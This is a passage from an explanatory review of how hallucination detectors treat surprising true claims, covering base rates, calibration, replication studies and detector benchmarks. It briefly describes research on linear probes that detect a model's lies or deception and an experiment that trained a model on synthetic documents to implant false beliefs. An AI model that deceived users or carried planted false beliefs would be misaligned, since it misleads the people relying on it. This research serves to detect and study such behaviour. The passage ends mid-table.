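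Surprise also depends on what someone has just read. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts in neuroscience and social science each new hypothesis with the five most similar earlier ones and their results. The experts considered the earlier results informative for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses and 8 of the 32 social science hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had labelled surprising, so those 21 may not have been real surprises. When GPT-5-mini was first given up to 25 related results, the number of surprises fell by 37%. A tester who collects ratings should therefore keep closely related claims apart, or reading the first will make the others less surprising.

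### BrainBench: perplexity against experts

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". Neuroscientists had to pick the real abstract, and a model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity.

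The models averaged 81.4% correct and the 171 experts 63.4%. The two groups also had difficulty with different abstracts, which matters more for comparing surprise scores. Luo and colleagues measured an abstract's difficulty for experts by the share who chose correctly, and its difficulty for a model by the perplexity of the altered version minus that of the real one. The model measure resembles a contrast score, and a negative value means that the true result is less likely than the false one under the model. The rank correlation between a model and the experts averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models.

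If the scores follow bell curves, the hardest fifth of abstracts for one model would include about 60% of the hardest fifth for another model. It would include only about 26% of the experts' hardest fifth, compared with 20% by chance alone.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each expert judged only six of the 200 abstracts, which left about five expert judgements per abstract. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the experts' reliability. Even with a reliability as low as 0.2, the corrected correlation would be about 0.34, and the hardest fifths would overlap by about 35%. So noise alone is unlikely to explain why models agree with each other so much more than with experts.

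BrainBench is better evidence about surprisal than AutoDiscovery, because it uses perplexity and its real abstracts report published findings. AutoDiscovery uses a model's stated verdicts, which may follow human expectations more closely than perplexity does. But BrainBench measures how hard it is to choose between two results, and an expert with no expectation about the result will do badly without being surprised by it. BrainBench also scores whole abstracts, and the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so perplexity might rank short claims differently when they are taken out of context.

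Other comparisons of surprisal with human judgement, such as Zhang and Evans's test on research abstracts, fall between these two. For metaphors, *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* reports a correlation of at most 0.42 between surprisal and novelty. The correlations were weakest for the most carefully controlled set of metaphors, which suggests that differences in wording and topic account for some of the agreement elsewhere.

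The closest comparison for popular belief is the commonsensicality study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which even the most accurate model was off by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. But that study did not measure surprisal or disagreement with true claims.

These studies therefore cover two of the six possible pairs of scores, and only approximately. They leave four pairs uncompared:

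- people's surprise ratings and popular disagreement
- people's surprise ratings and annotator rejection rates
- surprisal and annotator rejection rates
- popular disagreement and annotator rejection rates

Munnich and colleagues found that people doubt the research results that surprise them. This suggests that the first two pairs would be positively related, but it doesn't show how strongly.

### Five true claims, four scores

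The table shows how the scores could diverge if the raters are ordinary adults, the annotators can search for sources, and the scoring model is Llama-2, whose training data ends in September 2022 according to Luo and colleagues. The 61% comes from the Ipsos survey of 12 countries, and the other values are illustrative.

| True claim | Surprise rating (1–7) | Surprisal (bits per token) | Popular disagreement | Annotator rejection rate |
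|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected myth: the share of people in extreme poverty almost halved in the 20 years to 2017 | 5.5 | 3 | 61% (measured) | 10% |
| Famous oddity: Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the Sun | 6 | 2 | 55% | 5% |
| Obscure fact: Masahito Noto plays football | 1.5 | 8 | 1% | 20% |
| Counterintuitive research result: in a 1976 experiment, warning people about hindsight bias did not reduce it | 4 | 5 | 40% | 15% |
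| New result: in a 2024 study, language models beat neuroscientists at picking out real findings | 5 | 6 | 50% | 25% |

A tester who used the two highest-scoring claims as the surprising stratum would choose poverty and Venus by surprise rating or popular disagreement. Surprisal and the rejection rate would both select the footballer and the 2024 study instead. The scores differ because they answer different questions:

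- A surprise rating answers whether a claim conflicts with what a particular group of readers expects.
- Surprisal answers how predictable the wording is to a model trained on a particular body of text.
- Popular disagreement answers how many people hold the opposite belief.
- The annotator rejection rate answers how often a labelling procedure would mistake a truth for a falsehood. It is fairly high for the footballer because a search may find nothing about him.

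In statistics, *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the improbability of an observation, the change it causes in someone's beliefs, and the ordinary feeling of surprise. Surprisal measures improbability, AutoDiscovery measures the change in beliefs, and people's ratings measure the feeling. Popular disagreement and rejection rates measure none of these directly, since popular disagreement counts beliefs and rejection rates count verdicts.

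### Which score to use, and when to use two

A study of whether a detector discourages readers from accepting unexpected truths should stratify claims by how much people expected them to be true. The best measure is the probability that the detector's intended readers give each claim before learning whether it is true, and surprise ratings are a simpler substitute. Popular disagreement can be used instead when a suitable survey exists, but surveys seldom cover new research. The annotator rejection rate is better for checking labels than for defining strata, because annotators may reject a claim either because they disbelieve it or because they failed to find evidence for it.

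Surprisal is the easiest score to compute, but it suits a different question, whether a detector penalises improbable text. If its rank correlation is as low as BrainBench's, it would be a poor substitute for human judgement. AutoDiscovery's score is also easy to compute, but it has its own circularity. When the evidence for a claim is convincing, the shift in the model's belief depends mostly on how strongly the model disbelieved the claim at the start. A self-evaluation detector relies on much the same judgement from the model, so it would tend to flag the true claims that are rated surprising by this score.

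Crossing two scores, or sorting the claims by both at once, is most useful when a detector could be reacting to either of two properties. The 2024 study in the table is both unexpected to readers and improbable to the model, so a flag on that claim alone does not show which property matters. The Venus claim is unexpected to readers but easy for the model to predict, and the footballer claim is the reverse. A detector that flags many claims like the footballer one but few like the Venus one is probably reacting to improbable text. The opposite pattern would suggest that it has learned people's misconceptions, perhaps from labels that annotators got wrong.

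Crossing two measures works only if enough claims score high on one and low on the other. If a tester splits 1,000 true claims at the median of each score, and the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.15, about 226 claims will be unexpected but probable and another 226 expected but improbable. With a correlation of 0.93, there will be only about 60 of each, so the tester would need to search for claims like the ones about Venus and the footballer.

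Comparing popular disagreement with the rejection rate is also useful when the labels are in doubt. If annotators mostly reject verified truths that the public also disbelieves, their expectations are probably affecting their verdicts. If they mostly reject truths about which the public has no opinion, the more likely cause is that the evidence is hard to find, and better sources would help more than different annotators.

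## Why different base rates produce different false-positive rates

Even a detector that uses its evidence as well as possible can flag a larger share of surprising truths than of ordinary ones. This happens when surprising claims have a higher base rate of falsehood than ordinary claims.

### An ideal detector

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of truth after the evidence = odds of truth before the evidence × likelihood ratio

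The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a detector summarizes its evidence about each claim as one number, *x*, such as how well a set of documents supports the claim. *x* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for true claims and −1 for false claims. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2*x*), so an *x* of 0 leaves the odds of truth unchanged and an *x* of 1 multiplies them by about 7.4. The detector flags a claim when its probability of truth falls below one half, which is the same as its odds falling below 1.

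Suppose also that 90% of ordinary claims are true but only 20% of surprising ones are.

1. An ordinary claim starts with odds of 9, so the detector flags it only if the likelihood ratio is below 1/9, which means an *x* below −1.10.
2. That is 2.10 standard deviations below the mean for true claims, and 1.8% of true ordinary claims fall that low.
3. A surprising claim starts with odds of 1/4, so the detector flags it unless the likelihood ratio reaches 4, which takes an *x* of 0.69.
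4. That is only 0.31 standard deviations below the mean for true claims, and 38% of true surprising claims fall short of it.

| | Ordinary claims | Surprising claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims flagged (false-positive rate) | 1.8% | 38% |
| False claims missed | 54% | 4.5% |
| Errors of both kinds per 1,000 claims | 70 | 112 |

The evidence is equally good in both strata, with an AUROC of 0.92 in each, so the whole gap between false-positive rates of 1.8% and 38% comes from base rates. The detector also misses more than half of ordinary falsehoods. A developer could make the false-positive and miss rates the same in both strata by ignoring base rates and flagging every claim with an *x* below zero. The false-positive rate would then be 16% in each stratum, but total errors would rise to 159 per 1,000 claims in each.

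### Counting surprise twice

A detector can also apply the base rate twice. Its odds for a surprising claim then start at 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, and the claim needs an *x* of 1.39 to pass. The false-positive rate rises from 38% to 65%, while the share of missed falsehoods falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. Total errors rise from 112 to 137 per 1,000 claims. Among ordinary claims, by contrast, the detector flags fewer than one true claim in a thousand and misses 88% of the false ones.

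This could easily happen by accident. A token-probability score is already low for unlikely claims, so a developer who adds a separate penalty for implausibility counts it twice. A developer might also combine token probabilities with the model's stated confidence as if the two were independent, although both tend to be lower for claims that are unlikely under the model.

A tester can't identify the mistake from the false-positive rate alone. A detector that applied the base rate once would also flag 65% of the true claims in a stratum where 94% of claims were false. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to know what share of the claims are false and what probabilities the detector gave the claims.

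### Rates that cannot all be equal

Research on criminal justice has worked out which error rates can be equal across groups with different base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed how these findings fit together with an identity, which reads as follows for detectors:

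false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

In the surprising stratum above, 80% of claims are false, precision (the share of flags that are right) is 91%, and recall is 95.5%. The identity therefore gives a false-positive rate of 4 × (0.09/0.91) × 0.955, or 38%.

If a detector has the same precision and recall in two strata, its false-positive rate in each is proportional to the odds that a claim there is false. Those odds are 4 for the surprising claims and 1/9 for the ordinary ones, so the rates differ by a factor of 36. With 90% precision and 60% recall in both strata, for example, the detector would flag 27% of surprising truths and 0.7% of ordinary ones. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision and recall would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for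 Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Applied to detectors, it concerns three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each stratum, so that of the claims given a 70% chance of falsehood, 70% are false.
- True claims have the same average score in both strata.
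- False claims have the same average score in both strata.

All three can hold only if the strata have equal base rates or the detector is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Call the base rate *p*, the average score of true claims *a* and the average score of false claims *b*. Calibration makes the overall average score equal to the base rate:

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* = *p*, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *a*/(1 − *b*)

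If *a* and *b* are the same in both strata, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect detector, where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximate versions of the conditions can hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the detector is nearly perfect.

Neither result rules out equal false-positive rates. In the example, flagging every claim with an *x* below −0.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 64% in both strata. The drawback is unequal precision, since 98% of the flags on surprising claims would be right but only 59% of those on ordinary claims. The detector would also flag some ordinary claims that are 71% likely to be true and pass some surprising ones that are 93% likely to be false.

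The results don't excuse every gap in false-positive rates, because Chouldechova's identity holds for any detector, including the one that counts surprise twice. A developer who answers a complaint about a 65% false-positive rate by citing different base rates has shown only that some difference was to be expected.

### Calibration within a stratum

To find out whether a penalty is excessive, the tester can check calibration separately at each level of surprise. The tester takes the surprising claims, groups them by the detector's stated chance of falsehood, and compares that chance with the share that is actually false. The ideal detector passes in both strata, despite its 38% false-positive rate. The one that counts surprise twice fails in both:

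| Stated chance of falsehood | Surprising claims that are false | Ordinary claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 97% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% |

This check has to be done separately within each stratum because the errors are in opposite directions and can cancel out when the strata are pooled. If the test set had about 3.2 ordinary claims for every surprising one, half of all claims that the detector gave a 50% chance of being false would be false, so the detector would look perfectly calibrated at that level.

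Chouldechova's definition of calibration applies even to the many detectors whose scores aren't probabilities, because it requires only that a given score go with the same share of falsehoods in every group. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision. The ideal detector is calibrated, but 91% of its flags on surprising claims are right, compared with 74% on ordinary ones, because more of the surprising claims it flags lie far below the threshold.

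A detector's calibration depends on the mix of true and false claims in the stratum, but its false-positive rate does not. Suppose a tester pairs every surprising truth with one matched falsehood, so that half the surprising claims are false instead of 80%. The ideal detector still flags 38% of the truths. But among the claims it gives an 80% chance of being false, only 50% are now false, the same as in the table for the detector that counts surprise twice. The ideal detector is miscalibrated here because the tester changed the base rate; it was calibrated for the claims it was built for.

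Equal mixes of true and false claims are common in theory as well as in testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) derives a lower limit on how often base models make errors. One step of the proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and defines the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. That mix suits the proof, but a deployed detector receives a different one. A tester who uses balanced pairs should therefore reweight the claims to a realistic base rate before judging calibration.

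A bad detector can pass the calibration test. If 80% of surprising claims are false, a detector that ignored all evidence and gave every surprising claim an 80% chance of falsehood would be perfectly calibrated in that stratum, but it would flag every surprising truth. Its AUROC within the stratum would be 0.5, so the tester needs to report the AUROC within each stratum too.

### Are surprising claims more often false?

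The best evidence comes from projects that repeated published experiments. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* and recorded how surprising project members found each original result. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive finding, 35 produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. More surprising findings replicated less often, with a rank correlation of −0.24 between surprise and replication.

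That relationship is modest. If it is roughly linear, about 27% of the more surprising half replicated, compared with about 45% of the less surprising half. The original *p*-value predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.33. The correlation between surprise and replication weakened to −0.11 when a replication counted as successful if the original effect size fell within its margin of error.

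Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, reanalysed the same replications. In their model, a one-unit increase in rated surprise roughly halved the odds of success, and the 95% interval excluded zero effect. But the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without the effect, was 1 to 1.58 against the effect, too weak to settle the question. The finding therefore rests on about a hundred studies in one field, and two reasonable analyses of them differ in how strongly they support it. A replication project in cancer biology, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, leaves open whether the pattern extends to that field.

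Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, estimated how likely hypotheses were before anyone tested them. They had researchers bet on 44 of the psychology replications, then worked backwards from the market prices, using the studies' statistical power, to the probability that each hypothesis was true. The median was 8.8% before the original study and 56% after it. They suggest that the low starting figure may reflect top journals' preference for surprising findings. The traders expected 55% of the studies to replicate, but only 39% did, so the real starting probabilities may have been even lower.

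Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect*, use the same reasoning to explain why 50% of the cognitive psychology findings replicated but only 25% of the social psychology findings did. They estimate that social psychologists were testing less probable hypotheses, perhaps because their field values risky research more. Replication Index's *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* disputes this estimate, arguing that their method of using replications that came out in the opposite direction to count false findings rests on a false assumption.

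Researchers' expectations are some evidence of whether a result is true. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts for 103 published findings and concluded that surveys and betting markets can both help predict which will replicate. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers forecast 22 results from new experimental designs, but neither the market nor the survey did well. Surprise may therefore be a weaker sign of falsehood for new results than for published findings that others have had time to doubt.

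A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined methods for judging 274 replications across the social sciences and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020), in *Science is not a signal detection problem*, object more broadly to sorting findings into true and false, because real effects vary continuously in size. A surprising finding that failed to replicate may describe a real but small effect.

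None of these projects studied claims made by language models, whose base rates could be more extreme. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines a model that searches each day's news for an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of having happened. The model is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the event occurred. When it reports the event, it is wrong about ten times out of eleven. By the same arithmetic, when it reports no event, it is wrong about once in 99,000. Its surprising claims are false far more often than its unsurprising ones, despite the equal error rates.

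Surprising claims can also be true more often than unsurprising ones. TruthfulQA was designed to make models repeat popular misconceptions, and in such cases the true claim is more surprising than the false one. A model that has learned to correct misconceptions may be right most of the times it contradicts popular belief. The base rate would then not justify a detector that penalised all of that model's surprising claims. Developers should therefore measure the share of false claims at each level of surprise for each model and subject.

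### When a justified penalty is still costly

Even where most surprising claims are false, the true ones may be the most valuable things a model says. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* points out that evidence can do little to change belief in a theory that people already think is probable, such as the theory that six o'clock news programmes tend to start at about six. For the same reason, false alarms do the most harm when they flag true claims that readers did not already believe. The Open Science Collaboration similarly argues that a healthy research field will have many false starts, because there would be little reason to do research if initial ideas were always right.

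Flagging a claim when its probability of being false reaches one half assumes that a flagged truth and a missed falsehood are equally bad. Suppose instead that flagging a surprising truth is five times as bad as missing a falsehood. The best threshold for *x* in the surprising stratum then falls from 0.69 to −0.11, and the false-positive rate drops from 38% to 13%. Out of 1,000 surprising claims, the detector flags 27 truths instead of 76 but misses 150 falsehoods instead of 36.

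Critics of this leniency reply that improbable claims should have to meet a higher standard. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* cites Daryl Bem's nine studies that appeared to show people sensing the future, and argues that the effect's implausibility was the clearest sign that it wouldn't replicate. If belief in a claim is very low to begin with, one barely significant result shouldn't raise it much. The example gives this reply some support, since the share of unflagged surprising claims that are false rises from 23% at the original threshold to 46% at the lenient one.

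The better threshold depends on how readers use the claims. A scientist looking for ideas to test can tolerate many more falsehoods than a patient choosing a treatment can. A developer who thinks a missed falsehood is four times as bad as a flagged truth would choose the threshold that flags 65% of surprising truths. This choice is defensible if the developer makes it openly by moving the threshold. But a detector that reaches the same rate by counting surprise twice misstates the probabilities, so users with other priorities can't correct for it.

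Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. Wilson and Wixted say that research on improbable hypotheses needs stricter statistical tests or more powerful experiments to replicate as often as research on probable ones, but isn't inherently worse. In the betting study by Dreber and colleagues, a successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true to 98%. If the ideal detector's evidence separated true from false claims twice as widely, with means of 2 and −2, it would flag 4.9% of surprising truths instead of 38%, with the same base rates and the same threshold of one half. Checking a surprising claim against more sources before flagging it is therefore often more useful than debating the threshold.

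## Tests of detectors on unlikely or counterintuitive truths

Base rates can justify part of the gap between a detector's false-positive rates on ordinary and surprising truths. To find out whether real detectors have a larger gap than base rates justify, researchers would have to run them on true claims whose surprisingness is known and count how many they flag. No published test seems to have done this. Most tests report AUROC, and some measure a model's own accuracy, so they suggest how detectors treat surprising truths but don't show how many they flag.

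An AUROC does not fix the false-positive rate, even if the recall is known. Take two invented detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.75 and both catch half of all falsehoods:

- Detector A gives half of the falsehoods higher scores than any truth but can't tell the other half from truths. With the threshold just above the highest-scoring truth, it flags no truths at all.
- Detector B gives ordinary truths, which are half of all truths, lower scores than any falsehood, but can't tell surprising truths from falsehoods. To catch half of the falsehoods, it has to flag half of the surprising truths, for a pooled false-positive rate of 25%.

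### How surprise gets into the score

Surprise can affect the score of every detector family, but in different ways. Suppose a model, asked for Aladdin's nationality, answers "Persian" 60% of the time, "Chinese" 30% and something else 10%.

- Token-probability detectors rate "Chinese" as riskier than "Persian", because it has half the probability.
- Sampling detectors vary. If the main answer is "Chinese", about 70% of the extra samples will contradict it, compared with 40% for "Persian", so a detector that counts contradictions rates the truth as more suspect. Semantic entropy depends only on how widely the samples spread (1.3 bits here), so both answers get the same score.
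- Self-evaluation detectors ask the model to judge "Aladdin was Chinese", and a model that usually answers "Persian" will probably call the claim false or give it low confidence.
- Activation classifiers can learn to recognise likelihood instead of truth, if the true examples in their training data are mostly likely statements and the false ones mostly unlikely.
- External checkers may find only pages that repeat the misconception, or no pages at all. The model that compares the claim with the evidence may also misread evidence that conflicts with what it has learned.

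The first three families of detectors rely on the model's expectations rather than the reader's, so they will usually pass a truth that surprises readers if it appeared often in the model's training data.

### Probes when the truth is the unlikely answer

The simplest activation classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. A test by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examines whether such probes confuse truth with likelihood. The probes were built to catch lies and other deception, which is a narrower task than catching hallucinations because the model normally knows the right answer. Developers train assistant models to be honest, so true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, and a probe could learn either property. The test reverses the usual relationship:

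1. The model sees a game of yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as whether 7 is prime. The correct assessment accompanies each question.
2. A false answer earns a point and a true one earns nothing. In the published example, 14 of the first 16 answers are false.
3. In the last round, the researchers insert either the true or the false answer, and the probe scores it.

The test set contains 100 true answers and 100 false ones. As intended, the game made the false answer more likely than the true one in every pair. The average log-likelihood was −0.001 for the false answers, which means the model was almost certain to give them, and −4.383 for the true ones.

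The table gives the AUROCs of nine earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models.

| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
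| The question "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| The question "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.476 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |

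On Llama, three probes separated true from false answers almost perfectly, five did so weakly or moderately, and one did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.399. That probe scored a random true answer as more suspect than a random false one about 60% of the time, so at some thresholds it must flag a larger share of the true answers than of the false ones.

A probe that does well on one model may do poorly on another. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or untruthful scored from 0.302 to 0.870 across models. The probe trained on plain-text statements scored 0.982 on Llama but only 0.592 on Gemma 4. The training data for the two statement-based probes includes negations such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa", a true sentence that hardly anyone would write. Training on such sentences may help a probe tell truth from likelihood, but it clearly wasn't enough for the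 plain-text probe on Gemma 4.

A more direct remedy is to train on truths that the model finds improbable. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on similar statements and on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. The instruction raised the probability of the false answer above 99%. The probe scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on the three models. They say this is not very surprising, since they designed the training data to break the link between truth and likelihood. They also credit Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who studied how models represent true and false statements, with testing for the same confusion earlier.

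The test provides little evidence about surprising content, because a claim such as "11 is a prime number" is not surprising. The game made the true answer improbable, whereas "Aladdin was Chinese" is improbable because of the model's training data, so a probe could pass one kind of test and fail the other. The game also complicates the results, because a probe could do well by comparing the answer with the assessment in the prompt, or badly by responding to the points that false answers earn.

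Even a perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. It means that some threshold separates the true answers from the false ones among these 200, but a developer would normally choose the threshold using ordinary claims. If the game raised the scores of both true and false answers, that threshold could flag many of the true ones.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence about content in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that presented false claims as facts. In many cases, the model's internal representation of the claim came to resemble that of genuine knowledge, as measured partly with linear probes. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge. All the claims were false, so the experiment could not produce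 false positives. But if implausibility affects the representation of true claims in the same way, a probe might flag a real discovery that conflicts with much of what the model has learned, even after the model has trained on reports of it.

### Detecting doubt instead of error

Token-probability and sampling detectors measure how sure the model is, so they can flag truths it is unsure of and pass falsehoods it is sure of. *Rethinking Hallucinations* examines this problem by asking 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several forms, for instance with the answer options shuffled. It calls an answer consistent if two randomly chosen forms produce the same choice at least 80% of the time.

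A model can change its answers from one form to the next while its accuracy stays almost the same. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of the medical questions in the Med-HALT benchmark right in each form, but it changed its choice between forms on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy and changed its choice on only 31%. A detector based on doubt would probably flag more of Llama2-13B-Chat's correct answers than Llama3-8B-Instruct's.

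The paper then tests whether four detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. Two use the perplexities of the model's answers, one uses the similarity of internal representations, and one adapts the idea behind SelfCheckGPT. For each model, the paper averages a detector's scores over correct answers and over incorrect ones, which gives 16 pairs, and applies a Wilcoxon test to see whether the pairs differ systematically. It repeats this for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the number of detectors with a significant difference (*p* below 0.05).

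| Benchmark | Correct vs incorrect | Consistent vs inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The paper's conclusion that the detectors detect consistency rather than correctness is too strong, because half of the twelve tests found a difference between correct and incorrect answers, and on Wiki-FACTOR the two counts are equal. The conclusion fits TruthfulQA best, where most of the models' errors were consistent. TruthfulQA is also the most relevant of the three, since its questions target popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it whatever the wording, and its level of doubt does not distinguish the misconception from a fact.

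A small *p*-value shows that a difference exists but not how large it is, and the difference could even be in the wrong direction. The paper acknowledges that averaging the scores also hides how well they separate individual answers. It gives no false-positive rates and does not sort the correct answers by how surprising they are. Its results suggest that these detectors would mostly flag truths that a model states only under some wordings. Surprising truths may often be of this kind if the model's training data included both the truth and the misconception, but the paper doesn't test this.

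*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents Scientist QA, a benchmark that tests detectors on errors that models make despite knowing the relevant facts. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist with details that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who held the Gibbs Lectureship and belonged to the Royal Society but never won a Nobel Prize, and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. The answer is Witten, but a model that overlooks the detail about the Nobel Prize may well choose Einstein.

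The detectors scored answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some results cover only questions for which the model had correctly answered a separate check question about each scientist, which suggests that it had learned the facts it needed.

| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers (three designs) | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
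| SeSE, another uncertainty measure | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided check, with profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive check, with profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.518, barely better than chance. At most thresholds, it would probably flag nearly as large a share of correct answers as of wrong ones. Hu and colleagues say the errors are often confident, so disagreement between samples gives little warning of them.

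MiniCheck did much better when it received the scientists' full profiles after the model had answered, but these conditions were favorable. The profiles were complete and correct, whereas a search for evidence on a surprising discovery may find one paper or none.

The larger models all made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which was the case in 61% of the questions. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. These results contradict the idea that models simply prefer the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from more specific associations, such as between a person and a university or an award. A tester therefore could not use fame to sort these questions by how much the right answer conflicts with a model's expectations.

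### Asking a model whether a claim is true

On Scientist QA, models differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with less reasoning, averaged 97 when right and 76 when wrong, and GPT-5.2 averaged 91 and 84. DeepSeek V3.2's chat version averaged 85 in both cases, so no threshold on its confidence would have been much use.

The benchmark's check questions come closer to measuring false positives. Each question has two of them, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. In the Witten example, they ask whether Einstein and Witten received the Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that says no to the first has rejected a true fact. If a detector simply asked the model whether a claim was true, this would be a false positive. The published counts imply these rates:

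| Model | True facts rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 17.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 11.9% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, less reasoning | 1.2% | 1.7% |
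| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, more reasoning | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Claude with less reasoning erred mostly by rejecting true claims, and DeepSeek's chat version by accepting false ones. An overall accuracy figure would combine both kinds of error, but only rejecting true claims produces false positives. More reasoning cut Claude's rejections of true claims by more than two-thirds but slightly increased its acceptance of false ones. Gemini's results may be inflated because it helped write the questions.

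These are false-positive rates for a crude detector, but they are pooled. The facts concern scientists' degrees, awards and jobs. Nobody has rated how surprising they are, and many are probably obscure rather than surprising.

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) built a benchmark of 40 published findings from policy research and classed each as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive, according to what an informed layperson would expect. One counterintuitive finding is that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made them late more often. Four models answered questions about each finding under five prompts, ten times per prompt, for 8,000 answers.

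The evidence for the surprise labels is weak. The author assigned them, and three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine then predicted the outcomes without seeing the answers. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.32), and each got 63% to 65% right. Three people are too few to measure how surprising a case is, because the share of them who got it wrong can take only four values.

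The format of the questions is a bigger problem. In 26 cases, the model had to say whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy. The other 14 asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment, and models got 98.7% of these right. Thirteen of those 14 cases were counterintuitive, and the right answer to all 13 was no. When the two formats are pooled, the models appear to do much better on counterintuitive cases (about 87%) than on obvious ones (68%).

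These yes-or-no cases are also poorly suited to studying false positives, because a model passes by rejecting a plausible falsehood, such as the claim that the minimum wage cost jobs. A detector strongly biased toward answering no would get all 13 right and could still flag every surprising truth.

The three-way questions allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the five prompts, accuracy was no lower on the 8 counterintuitive cases (69%) than on the 13 obvious ones (68.2%), but results differed greatly between prompts. The last column in the table, which combines the obvious and ambiguous cases, is calculated from the published averages.

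| Prompt | Counterintuitive (8 cases) | Obvious and ambiguous (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
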